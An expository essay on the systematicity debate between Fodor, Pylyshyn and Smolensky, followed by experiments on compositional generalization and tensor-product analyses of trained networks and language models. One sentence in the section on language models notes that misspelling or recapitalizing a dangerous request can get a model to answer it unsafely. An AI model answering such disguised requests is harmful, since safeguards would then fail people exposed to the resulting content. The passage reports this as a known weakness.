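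Systematicity needs no idealization. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase can stand on either side of "loves", one rule gives four sentences, and anyone who has mastered it knows them all. Understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, so thoughts must come in clusters as sentences do. The simplest explanation is that the thoughts in a cluster have the same parts.

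Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals without language. They were prepared to bet that any animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

The shared parts must also keep their meanings. Knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" is little help with "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died, and if all sentences were like this one, knowing some of them would not help with the others. Words usually do keep their meanings when combined, so a brown cow is both brown and a cow.

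The last premise is that people who infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" will also infer it when the sentence mentions Susan too. A network with a separate node for each sentence could make the first inference without the second. It could simplify sentences that join one, three or five names but not two, four or six, or only sentences it learned on a particular day.

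A connectionist could stipulate that every network with a node for one thought also has nodes for its rearrangements. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a theory must also explain how nature produces only minds with this property, and that the only known mechanism is a system of structured symbols. A network can implement such a system, but connectionism is then a theory of the mind's hardware.

This is a powerful argument against networks that give each thought its own unit. It also works against a network that has one unit for John as agent and another for John as patient. These two units have no more in common than any other pair, so a network could have one and lack the other. And to keep "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" apart from its rearrangements, such a network needs units as specific as "agent of a hating of Sally". The number of units then approaches the number of sentences.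 (Fodor and Pylyshyn mention an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.)

Distributed patterns have parts, but it is disputed whether those parts are constituents. The pattern for a cup, for example, may include an active unit for "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that such a unit is not a constituent in their sense. Being unmarried is part of the definition of a bachelor, but the word "unmarried" is not part of the word "bachelor". In the same way, a feature can help to define a concept without being a constituent of it in the way that "Mary" is a constituent of "John loves Mary".

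### Coffee in a cup, in a can and on a tree

Smolensky answered that their argument applied only to networks in which single units stand for whole concepts or propositions. In a distributed network, he argued, a complex state contains smaller patterns that have meanings of their own. His example came from Pylyshyn, who had suggested in a 1984 debate that a network's representation of coffee must be its representation of a cup with coffee minus that of a cup without coffee.

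The first four features in this table are from Smolensky's list for a cup of coffee. The last three extend the example to a can of roasted beans and a coffee tree in fruit.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Coffee, from the cup | Coffee, from the can | Coffee, from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
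| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Beans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Beans touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red fruit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting the second column from the first leaves hot liquid, brown liquid touching porcelain and a burnt smell. This pattern represents coffee, but only coffee in a cup. The same subtraction for the can or the tree leaves a different pattern, and a man with coffee would give yet another. The division into parts is also rough, because "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to the coffee and the cup together.

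Smolensky accepted both points and made them part of his theory. In a symbolic program, the symbol for coffee is the same everywhere, and the other symbols around it supply the context. In a distributed network, the context is part of the symbol, because it changes which units are active in the pattern for coffee. Smolensky said the various coffee patterns have a family resemblance. In the table, the cup's pattern shares the burnt smell with the can's, and the can's shares the beans with the tree's, but the cup's and the tree's share nothing. Smolensky relied on such overlaps to argue that approximately equivalent patterns could function as a single symbol.

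Fodor and Pylyshyn had seen a version of this proposal and thought it could not support reasoning. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. If it stood for slightly different relations in the two premises, someone would have to explain what kind of similarity between them guarantees the conclusion. It isn't enough that both relations are transitive, because "furrier than" is transitive too. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about whether turtles are slower than Ferraris.

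Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) made the same point against the coffee example in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990. Their explanation of systematicity requires related thoughts to have a part in common. If the pattern for coffee in a cup occurs only in thoughts about cups, thoughts about cans or trees do not have it as a part.

The context dependence in the table affects how well a network can transfer what it learns. Suppose a network learns that coffee contains caffeine from the cup pattern alone, by connecting each of that pattern's three active features to an output unit with a weight of one third. The output is then 1 for coffee in a cup, one third for coffee in a can and 0 for coffee on a tree. People who learn this fact about coffee apply it to all three. A richer set of features would give more overlap. Context dependence is also sometimes useful,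 since only the coffee in the cup can burn someone's tongue. But overlap only makes transfer more or less likely, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why transfer happens without fail.

### Parts that exist only in a sum

Smolensky's second reply used tensor products, which avoid this problem because they use the same vector for John whether he is agent or patient.

Fodor and McLaughlin now objected that John's vector is not there. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their definition, which makes one expression a Classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token an expression is to produce a physical instance of it. Nobody can write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jack". But the tensor product table for "John loves Mary" has these rows:

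$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1.4&0.2\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

John's vector, (1, 1, 0), does not appear anywhere in the combined pattern. The 1.4 in the middle row is the sum of 0.6 from John as agent and 0.8 from Mary as patient, and no unit in that row holds either amount separately.

Fodor and McLaughlin's objection matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn had required in 1988 that the physical counterparts of symbols, and the relations among them, cause a system's behaviour. The activations of the binding units affect what a network does next, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a vector with no physical instance affects nothing. They were willing to say that tensor products have constituents in an extended sense, but they accused Smolensky of confusing a pattern that represents a structure with a pattern that has one.

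They added that one cannot tell from a sum which terms produced it. The table above is the sum of John as agent and Mary as patient. It is also the sum of its two columns, which are the filler (0.6, 1.4, 0.8) in the role (1, 0) and the filler (0.8, 0.2, −0.6) in the role (0, 1). Those fillers represent no one, but they give the same table.

In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini (1996) replied that written sentences have the same problem. Someone could divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A Classical machine divides it in the right places because its mechanism responds to the spaces, and a tensor product network divides its patterns correctly because its connections fit its role vectors. In both cases the correct division depends on the mechanism as well as the expression.

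This is a good answer to the worry about many possible divisions, and it also helps with the question of causes. If the next layer of the network is linear, its response to the whole pattern is exactly the sum of the responses it would give to John as agent and to Mary as patient. Replacing John with Bill changes only the agent's contribution. We can therefore credit a definite share of the effect to each part, although no single unit carries that part. But in a network with thresholds or S-shaped response curves, the effect of one part can depend on the others.

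Fodor and McLaughlin's definition also divides networks in a strange place. If each role has its own slot, the table becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

with John's vector in the first column and Mary's in the second. Now both names are physically present whenever the sentence is. Yet, as Smolensky had shown, a linear network with slots works just like one with distributed roles. By the definition, one of these networks has Classical constituents and the other doesn't, although no experiment on their normal behaviour could distinguish them. A network that binds by synchronous firing passes the test as well, since the units for John really do fire whenever it represents "John loves Mary". A difference that comes and goes with the choice of coordinates looks like a fact about hardware, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had themselves insisted that hardware is irrelevant to psychology.

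In the 1990s, Smolensky answered at length that activations and weights cause everything a network does, but don't fully explain it. He argued that the vectors encode trees like those in linguistics, and that the mathematics of these trees explains why the network computes the function it does, including why its abilities come in systematic clusters. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, gave only a partial reply for lack of space. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still thought the solution failed. In his view, trees that exist only in the theorist's description can't explain what people are able to think, and if the trees are really in the head, the theory is Classical.

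Smolensky's separation resembles the way an engineer explains a bridge's motion as the sum of several simple vibrations, each at its own frequency. Each point of the bridge has only one position at any moment, and none of the vibrations is a separate piece of steel. The analysis is still correct, and it predicts which gusts of wind are dangerous. Whether to call one of the vibrations a cause is partly a matter of taste. Fodor is right, though, that such an explanation must be shown to work for the networks in people's heads, and Smolensky had demonstrated it only for networks he designed himself.

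### Two kinds of compositionality

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder suggested that both sides had been using the word "compositional" for two different things. A scheme is concatenative if it builds a complex expression out of parts that remain inside it, as words do in a written sentence. A scheme is functionally compositional if reliable general procedures can produce a complex expression from its parts and recover the parts from it. Every concatenative scheme is functionally compositional, but not the other way round.

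Van Gelder's example was the method that the logician Kurt Gödel used to turn formulas into numbers. Let John be 1, loves 2 and Mary 3. Raise the first three prime numbers to these powers in the order of the words, and multiply:

$$\text{John loves Mary} = 2^1 \times 3^2 \times 5^3 = 2250$$

$$\text{Mary loves John} = 2^3 \times 3^2 \times 5^1 = 360$$

We can find the first word of a sentence by counting how many times 2 divides its number. It divides 2,250 once, which gives "John", and 360 three times, which gives "Mary". The procedure always recovers "Mary" from 360, even though the number doesn't contain the word as the written sentence does. Tensor products, circular convolution and Pollack's compressed trees are functional schemes of the same sort, though their reliability varies.

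Van Gelder saw this as the real difference between the two camps. Classical theorists are committed to concatenation, so a network with merely functional compositionality could be used to explain the same phenomena without being a classical symbol system. Guarini reached a similar conclusion from the definition of implementation. The causal steps in taking apart a tensor product do not correspond one for one to those in taking apart a sentence, so the network can't implement the machine that processes sentences.

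Aydede disagreed. The two conditions in Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a Classical theory, structured representations and operations sensitive to that structure, don't mention concatenation, and the historical arguments for a language of thought don't need it. A network that meets both conditions with superimposed vectors would therefore have a language of thought, perhaps of a new and exciting kind. Aydede left open whether any existing network met the second condition, and observed that Fodor and McLaughlin had treated it as obvious, without arguing for it, that no network could do so without physically present parts.

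The text of 1988 is less clear on this than either side suggests. A footnote by Fodor and Pylyshyn gives the rule that maps expressions to brain states:

$$F[P\,\&\,Q] = B(F[P],\,F[Q])$$

Here *F* gives the brain state for an expression, and *B* is a physical relation between the states for its two parts. A tensor product qualifies if *B* can be any rule for deriving the whole's state from the parts' states, but not if *B* has to relate two states that both exist at the time. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* takes the stricter view, that a complex symbol needs literal parts, in space or in time. It finds a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument but still concludes that the supposed counterexamples from connectionism fail.

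*On being systematically connectionist* reports that by 1994 no major defender of the Classical view had conceded in print that a network offered a non-Classical explanation of systematicity. The terms of the debate were so unsettled that none of them had to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the debate was about whether thoughts have meaningful constituents, and whether a constituent contributes the same thing to every thought in which it occurs, rather than strictly about compositionality. Smolensky defended both the coffee patterns and the tensor products, but only the tensor products have a constituent that stays the same from one thought to another.

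The two accounts also predict different errors. If a network's role vectors overlap, its errors should increase with the number of items in the structure and should involve fillers of similar roles. A symbol system makes no such errors unless someone adds a source of noise. Measurements of how people misremember who did what to whom could therefore support one account or the other, which arguments about the word "constituent" can't do.

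### Whether either theory explains systematicity

In another objection, which Guarini quotes, Fodor and McLaughlin argued that Smolensky can wire a network to represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it represents "Mary loves John", but he could equally well wire one to represent "John loves Mary" if and only if it represents *The Last of the Mohicans*. On the Classical picture, they wrote, the connection between a thought and its rearrangement is built in.

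Guarini blamed the breadth of the term "connectionist". If any parallel network counts as connectionist, then connectionism in general implies nothing about systematicity. A tensor product network is more specific. Given vectors for John, Mary, loving and the roles, multiplication and addition produce all the rearrangements, whether or not the designer wants them.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa applied the same demand to the Classical side. Suppose a grammar has three rules: a sentence consists of a subject, the word "loves" and an object; the only subject is "John"; and the only object is "Mary". This grammar is Classical, since it has symbols, parts and rules that apply by virtue of form, but it produces "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". To get both, a theorist has to add that the same words can be subjects and objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this assumption in their own explanation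 when they put "John" and "the girl" into one class of noun phrases. They cited evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subjects and objects as phrases of different kinds. That evidence supports the assumption but doesn't explain why minds satisfy it.

Aizawa compared explaining systematicity to explaining why Venus never appears far from the Sun in the sky. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could reproduce this by making one circle in Venus's motion keep pace with the Sun, but nothing in their theory required it. If Venus orbits the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, it can't appear far from the Sun. Aizawa held that an explanation of systematicity should be of the second kind, and that neither Classical theory nor connectionism has one. Hadley likewise noted that, in a sense, neither architecture makes systematicity necessary.

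The Classical theorist assumes a single class of noun phrases, and in much the same way Smolensky assumes a single set of filler vectors that can go with any role. Both assumptions are simple, and without them a system would need separate stocks of subjects and objects and would have to learn every name twice. This economy may be the best explanation available. It supports both theories over networks with a unit for every thought, but gives no reason to prefer one theory to the other.

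The regularities themselves are also disputed. *Connectionism and the language of thought* reports that some connectionists rejected Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge because they thought these regularities were not real, whereas Smolensky took it seriously. Language does have gaps. English speakers can say "give a book to the library" or "give the library a book", but although they can say "donate a book to the library", they don't say "donate the library a book". The philosopher Kent Johnson argued in 2004 that natural languages are not systematic in the sense the argument needs. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves allowed that it was uncertain exactly how systematic languages are, and they excluded vocabulary from their claim, since someone can learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer".

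Inference looks even less uniform. In a task devised by Peter Wason, people decide which cards to turn over to check whether a rule of the form "if P, then Q" holds. In a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, nearly three quarters of the students chose correctly when the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Almost none did when the rule concerned letters and numbers. If the mind used one mechanism for every inference of the same logical form, the difference should not be so large. Defenders of the Classical view can reply that a rule about what people must do differs in form from a rule about what is on a card, or that people have the same competence in both cases but other factors interfere. The second reply weakens the argument from systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had preferred to the argument from productivity because systematicity was supposed to be visible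 in what people actually do.

The core of the claim survives these exceptions. It is still hard to find an adult who can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John, and *Systematicity redux*, a later defence, restates the dilemma for any connectionist who grants that thought is systematic. But this kind of regularity has more than one possible cause. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who knows what "the kitten sleeps" means and how kittens and puppies are related, and so can work out "the puppy sleeps". Constituents with fixed meanings would explain this. A network that gives similar words similar patterns would also extend what it had learned about kittens to puppies, though less reliably as the words became less alike.

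## What trained networks turn out to contain

Smolensky and his colleagues built roles and fillers into their networks by hand, so those networks could not show whether learning alone would produce anything similar. An ordinary recurrent network or transformer starts training with random weights and no built-in rules. To find out what it learns, researchers test it on new combinations of familiar words and examine and edit its internal vectors.

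### New commands from familiar words

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument about John and Mary into an experiment. Their test, SCAN, is a miniature language with 13 words and 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left", for example, means LTURN JUMP, and "turn left twice" means LTURN LTURN. They tried 180 versions of a model in which a recurrent network reads a command one word at a time and compresses it into a vector, and a second network turns the vector into actions.

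| What was new in the test | Score of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on that phrase alone | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on that word alone | 1.2% |

A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". The networks could do something similar with "turn left" because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". In a distributed network, learning transfers between commands whose vectors overlap. After training, the vectors for "run" and "look" had a cosine of 0.73, but no training command had a cosine above 0.15 with "jump", so little of what the networks learned about other commands transferred to it.

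Lake and Baroni accepted that the network may have had too little evidence that "jump" is the same kind of word as "run", so they added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. With eight of them, the network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The improvement was gradual, whereas a system that had learned the rule would have gone straight to a perfect score. Even the successful networks made odd mistakes, such as one that carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

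*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Loula and colleagues designed a fairer version of the test, in which training included each word in combination with others and only the arrangement was new, as in "jump around right". They found more signs of systematic behaviour but reached the same conclusion. Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks, which process several neighbouring words at once, did better than recurrent ones but made errors that followed no rule.

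### Practice at combining words

An ordinary transformer can do much better if its training rewards working out word meanings from examples and combining them. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained one on a long series of small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In every task, the network receives a few instructions with their correct outputs, then a new instruction to carry out. Memorizing word meanings doesn't help because they change from task to task. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can work out new meanings only from the examples in its input.

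To compare the network with people, Lake and Baroni taught 25 volunteers a made-up language from 14 examples. Some of its words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. On ten new instructions, the volunteers were right 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, the volunteers scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's scores come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the most systematic of the trained copies made no mistakes.

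The network also made some of the same errors as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. This is partly because its training deliberately included such errors, at about the rate people made them. A symbolic model built with the correct grammar and the same kinds of mistakes predicted people's answers equally well. In a second task, 29 people guessed the outputs of unknown instructions without seeing any examples. After training on some of these people's guesses, the network predicted the other people's guesses better than the symbolic model did.

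With similar training, the error rate fell below 1% on SCAN's tests of new words, including "jump", and on comparable tests in a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas. These tests cover new words and new word combinations but not new sentence structures.

This result answers only part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. They wanted an architecture that guarantees systematic thought, and a transformer doesn't provide one, because the same design predicted human answers very poorly when Lake and Baroni trained it only to copy its examples. In Lake and Baroni's account, a network becomes systematic through practice. They describe it as a model of adult skill and leave open how people acquire that skill, so it is still unclear whether children get similar practice.

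### How language models do

In 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had more trouble with the made-up language than the volunteers or the specially trained network did, as Devitt reported for New York University. Those models are long out of date, and Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, judged that a gap between networks and people remained but was smaller than ever. They suggest that predicting text is a form of the practice described above, since a model often has to learn a new word or pattern from earlier in a passage and use it a few lines later.

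Language models can combine familiar elements in new ways. For example, a model can write a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, although its training text is unlikely to have contained one. About 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a grammatical structure that did not appear in its training text.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20b, a fairly small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, on tasks much like SCAN, with at least one worked example in every prompt. It scored above 96% at arithmetic with a multiplication and an addition, predicting the output of short programs, putting sentences into the present tense, and turning them into questions. It scored 94% at making sentences passive and 76% at syllogisms. One of the sentences, almost certainly new to the model, was "The swimmer who the polite politician advised avoided the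 accountant near the clever gardener".

Griffiths and colleagues also list failures that look piecemeal. Misspelling a dangerous request or changing its capitalization can lead a model to answer it unsafely, and the statistics of the training text can interfere with systematic reasoning. But people aren't perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they are more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion is believable.

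### Fitting tensor products to a network's vectors

A network could succeed at these tasks without containing anything like roles and fillers. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* introduced a way to check. The networks in its main experiment read a sequence of up to six digits, compress it into one vector, and write the digits out again from that vector. The experimenter first guesses which roles the vector might use, such as each digit's position from the left. A much simpler model then has to reproduce the network's vectors, using only a sum of tensor products and one linear adjustment:

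$$v = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Training adjusts the filler vectors *f*, the role vectors *r*, the matrix *W* and the constants *b* until the simple model's vectors are as close as possible to the network's. The experimenter then feeds the simple model's vectors to the part of the network that writes out the digits, without retraining it. If the output is still correct, the sum of tensor products contains everything this part needs, in a form it can use.

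Few codes satisfy the formula. For example, if the roles are positions from the left, the vector for the letters Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. A network that gave each sequence a separate arbitrary vector would not satisfy this equation.

The table shows how often the output stayed correct for networks that had learned four different tasks. In the interleaving task, a network must take digits alternately from the two ends of the sequence.

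| Task | Roles count from the left | Roles count from the right | Roles count from both ends | Same role for every digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reversing | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Interleaving | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sorting | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

The networks therefore learned role schemes that suited their tasks. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and the sorting networks had largely discarded it. The method can also fail. No role scheme fitted a design that reads and writes in both directions, though that design copied only 83% of sequences correctly. For four sentence-processing networks of the time, a description that ignored word order worked nearly as well as any role scheme on most tests, perhaps because training had seldom required the networks to use word order.

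In 2020 Paul Soulos and colleagues applied the method to recurrent networks trained on SCAN and changed the networks' output by editing one part of a vector at a time. These edits test whether a network responds to the parts separately, which replacing the whole vector doesn't show.

### Squares and colours in Othello

Researchers often train a small decoder, called a probe, to read some fact from a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Lee and colleagues tested for both presence and use in an eight-layer transformer that had learned to predict legal Othello moves from 20 million game records, without ever receiving a picture of the board. Their tensor product probe read the board from the transformer's activity with 99% accuracy.

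To find out whether the transformer uses this information, they edited its activity as if one or more squares had changed colour or become empty. They then compared the moves it predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was close to zero, so the board representation drives the model's predictions.

It is less clear whether the transformer builds this representation from separate squares and colours. Edits worked equally well with older probes, which have an unrelated direction for each pair of square and colour. The tensor product probe also reached 99% accuracy on artificial vectors in which every pair had its own random direction, so its accuracy can't show that the pairs share a structure.

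The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its real neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares accounted for 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors, compared with 24% when the probe learned from the random directions. Lee and colleagues say they do not claim that the transformer itself computes tensor products.

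### Roles and fillers in large language models

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, applied the fitting method to seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b. They began with the vector at the full stop after a sentence or list, which could contain information about everything before it. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the words from this vector, then gave that network tensor product approximations of the vector instead.

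For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", both kinds of vector gave perfect reconstructions. For longer sentences with varied grammar, roles based on a word's position from both ends worked much better than grammatical roles. The full stop therefore seems to record mainly word order, and much less of the sentence's grammar.

These results leave open whether the language model uses the structure, since a different network read the vectors. McCoy and colleagues therefore returned to GPT-OSS and the six tasks, this time replacing the model's vectors for each problem with tensor product approximations, at every word and in all 25 layers, and letting the model finish the task. The most successful roles specified each word's place in the problem, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter in the list called *x*". The vector at each word represented that word and all the earlier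 ones. With these replacements, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

The next experiment edited individual parts. If a vector is a sum of filler-role pairs, one can subtract a pair and add another. To change the list Q, M, Z into Q, M, U, for instance, one computes

$$v' = v - W(f_Z \otimes r_3) + W(f_U \otimes r_3)$$

where *r*₃ is the role of third item. This changes every number in the vector slightly, but it should change only one letter in the model's answer.

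GPT-OSS gave the answer appropriate to the edited problem 90.3% of the time on average across 31 kinds of edit. In sums such as −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the vector for 3 with the one for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 98% of the time. The researchers also edited roles. When they moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model responded as though the economists had been polite. Such edits worked 98% of the time for adjectives, 96% for relative clauses and 89% for phrases such as "near the famous runner".

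Editing the vector at a word was nearly enough to change which word was present. Moving a word to a different role also required editing the vectors of other words, which suggests that the model spreads information about structure across the text.

These edits test Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a part with no separate physical existence can't cause anything. Subtracting such a part from GPT-OSS's vectors usually has the same effect as removing the corresponding word from the sentence. Unlike Smolensky's early networks, GPT-OSS learned its own representations.

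The method still has important limits. Researchers have to propose the roles themselves. The fit can't distinguish tensor products from related schemes such as circular convolution, because the linear adjustment can turn one into the other. Nor does it show how the model constructs its vectors. A short program could solve all six tasks perfectly, whereas ordinary conversation may depend much less on this kind of structure.

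### Binding people to places and variables to values

Other studies have examined how a model links the items that belong together in a text. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied how a language model given "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand" can identify where Bob lives. In models from the Pythia and LLaMA families, they found evidence that the vectors for a name and its country contain matching tags, added to the content of each. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags by adding and subtracting vectors, the models tended to swap the countries in their answers too. The tags therefore influence the answers, in addition to being detectable by a probe.

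Matching tags bind items together, as simultaneous firing does in synchrony models. The tags can be added rather than multiplied because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every word.

Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger later found that binding by order of mention becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, where models also use the content of the bound items. This mixture is less uniform than the variables of a computer program, where the tenth works exactly like the first.

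A transformer can nevertheless learn to handle variables. In 2025 Yiwei Wu, Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained one from scratch on short programs in which one variable might refer to another, which in turn referred to a number. The network first learned to answer with numbers from the program, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early lines, and finally learned to follow the chain of references. They edited the network's activity to trace how its attention heads pass information from one line to the next.

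In 2025, Smolensky and his colleagues took the opposite approach, starting with symbolic programs and building transformers that run them. They wrote each program as a set of if-then rules, like the production systems of the 1980s, and compiled the rules into a transformer's weights. Attention finds the earlier position that meets a rule's condition, and the network copies information from there. Such a network can infer a template from an example in its input and apply it to new words. McCoy and colleagues describe this work as showing what transformers could do, while their own study examines what trained models do.

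Under Smolensky's 1988 definitions, the compiled network implements its program. The trained models fit his idea of refinement better, because describing them in terms of roles and fillers works only most of the time.

### Have networks replaced symbols or rediscovered them?

Griffiths and colleagues argue that the success of neural networks weakens a traditional reason for believing that human thinking must use symbols. That reason was people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. Networks whose designers gave them no symbols now show much the same abilities, so the abilities alone no longer support the conclusion.

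Griffiths and colleagues still keep a place for symbols, using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. Marr's computational level specifies the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. His algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to approach that solution. Griffiths and colleagues think grammar and logic remain good descriptions of the problems people solve, while networks give an increasingly complete account of how people solve them.

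McCoy and colleagues instead argue that the networks succeed because they formed symbolic structure during training, so their success is no reason to drop symbols from theories of thinking. They also deny that the networks are ordinary symbol systems, because one edit in ten has no effect on them, which would not happen in a true symbol system. They favour Smolensky's 1988 "limitivist" position.

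Their most interesting evidence for this comes from the vectors at full stops. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the reconstructing network recovered 71% of the complex sentences from the model's own vectors but 96% from the tensor product approximations, even though it was trained only on the model's own vectors. They conclude that these vectors contain a noisy version of the symbolic structure and that the approximation removes the noise. This is reasonable, but almost any kind of smoothing can make vectors easier to decode. The 90.3% success rate of the edits is also ambiguous, because some failures may come from an imperfect fit rather than from the model.

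The two readings conflict less than they seem to, and Thomas McCoy co-wrote both papers. Griffiths and colleagues allow that symbols could regain support at the algorithmic level if researchers showed that networks produce these behaviours by implementing symbolic systems. If the findings about GPT-OSS hold for language models in general, those models are no longer examples of systematic behaviour without symbolic structure, and such behaviour is again some evidence for symbols. That evidence would support Smolensky's superimposed, approximate symbols as much as the separate symbols of a Classical machine.

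Other work gives reason to doubt that this structure is general. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest how a network could have compositional vectors and still fail in this way. In some systems, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But these systems learn a separate vector for each word, so if "queen" never occurred in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. A larger network might likewise form orderly representations only for the combinations its training covered.

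The training data complicates both readings. Language models learn from human language, computer code and mathematics, which are symbol systems, and the smaller networks learned from exercises that followed exact rules. Griffiths and colleagues note that networks have shown these human-like abilities only after such training. The systematic structure inside a language model may therefore reflect the minds of the people who wrote its training text, in which case it can't explain how human minds came to have that structure.

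People also grow up among symbol systems, but they learn from far less data. Children need an estimated 10 to 100 million words to learn a language, while large models train on trillions. Models trained on only as many words as a child gets have much weaker linguistic abilities, and networks trained on video recorded from a child's point of view do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. A network that acquired such abilities from that kind of experience would be much better evidence about how people acquire them.
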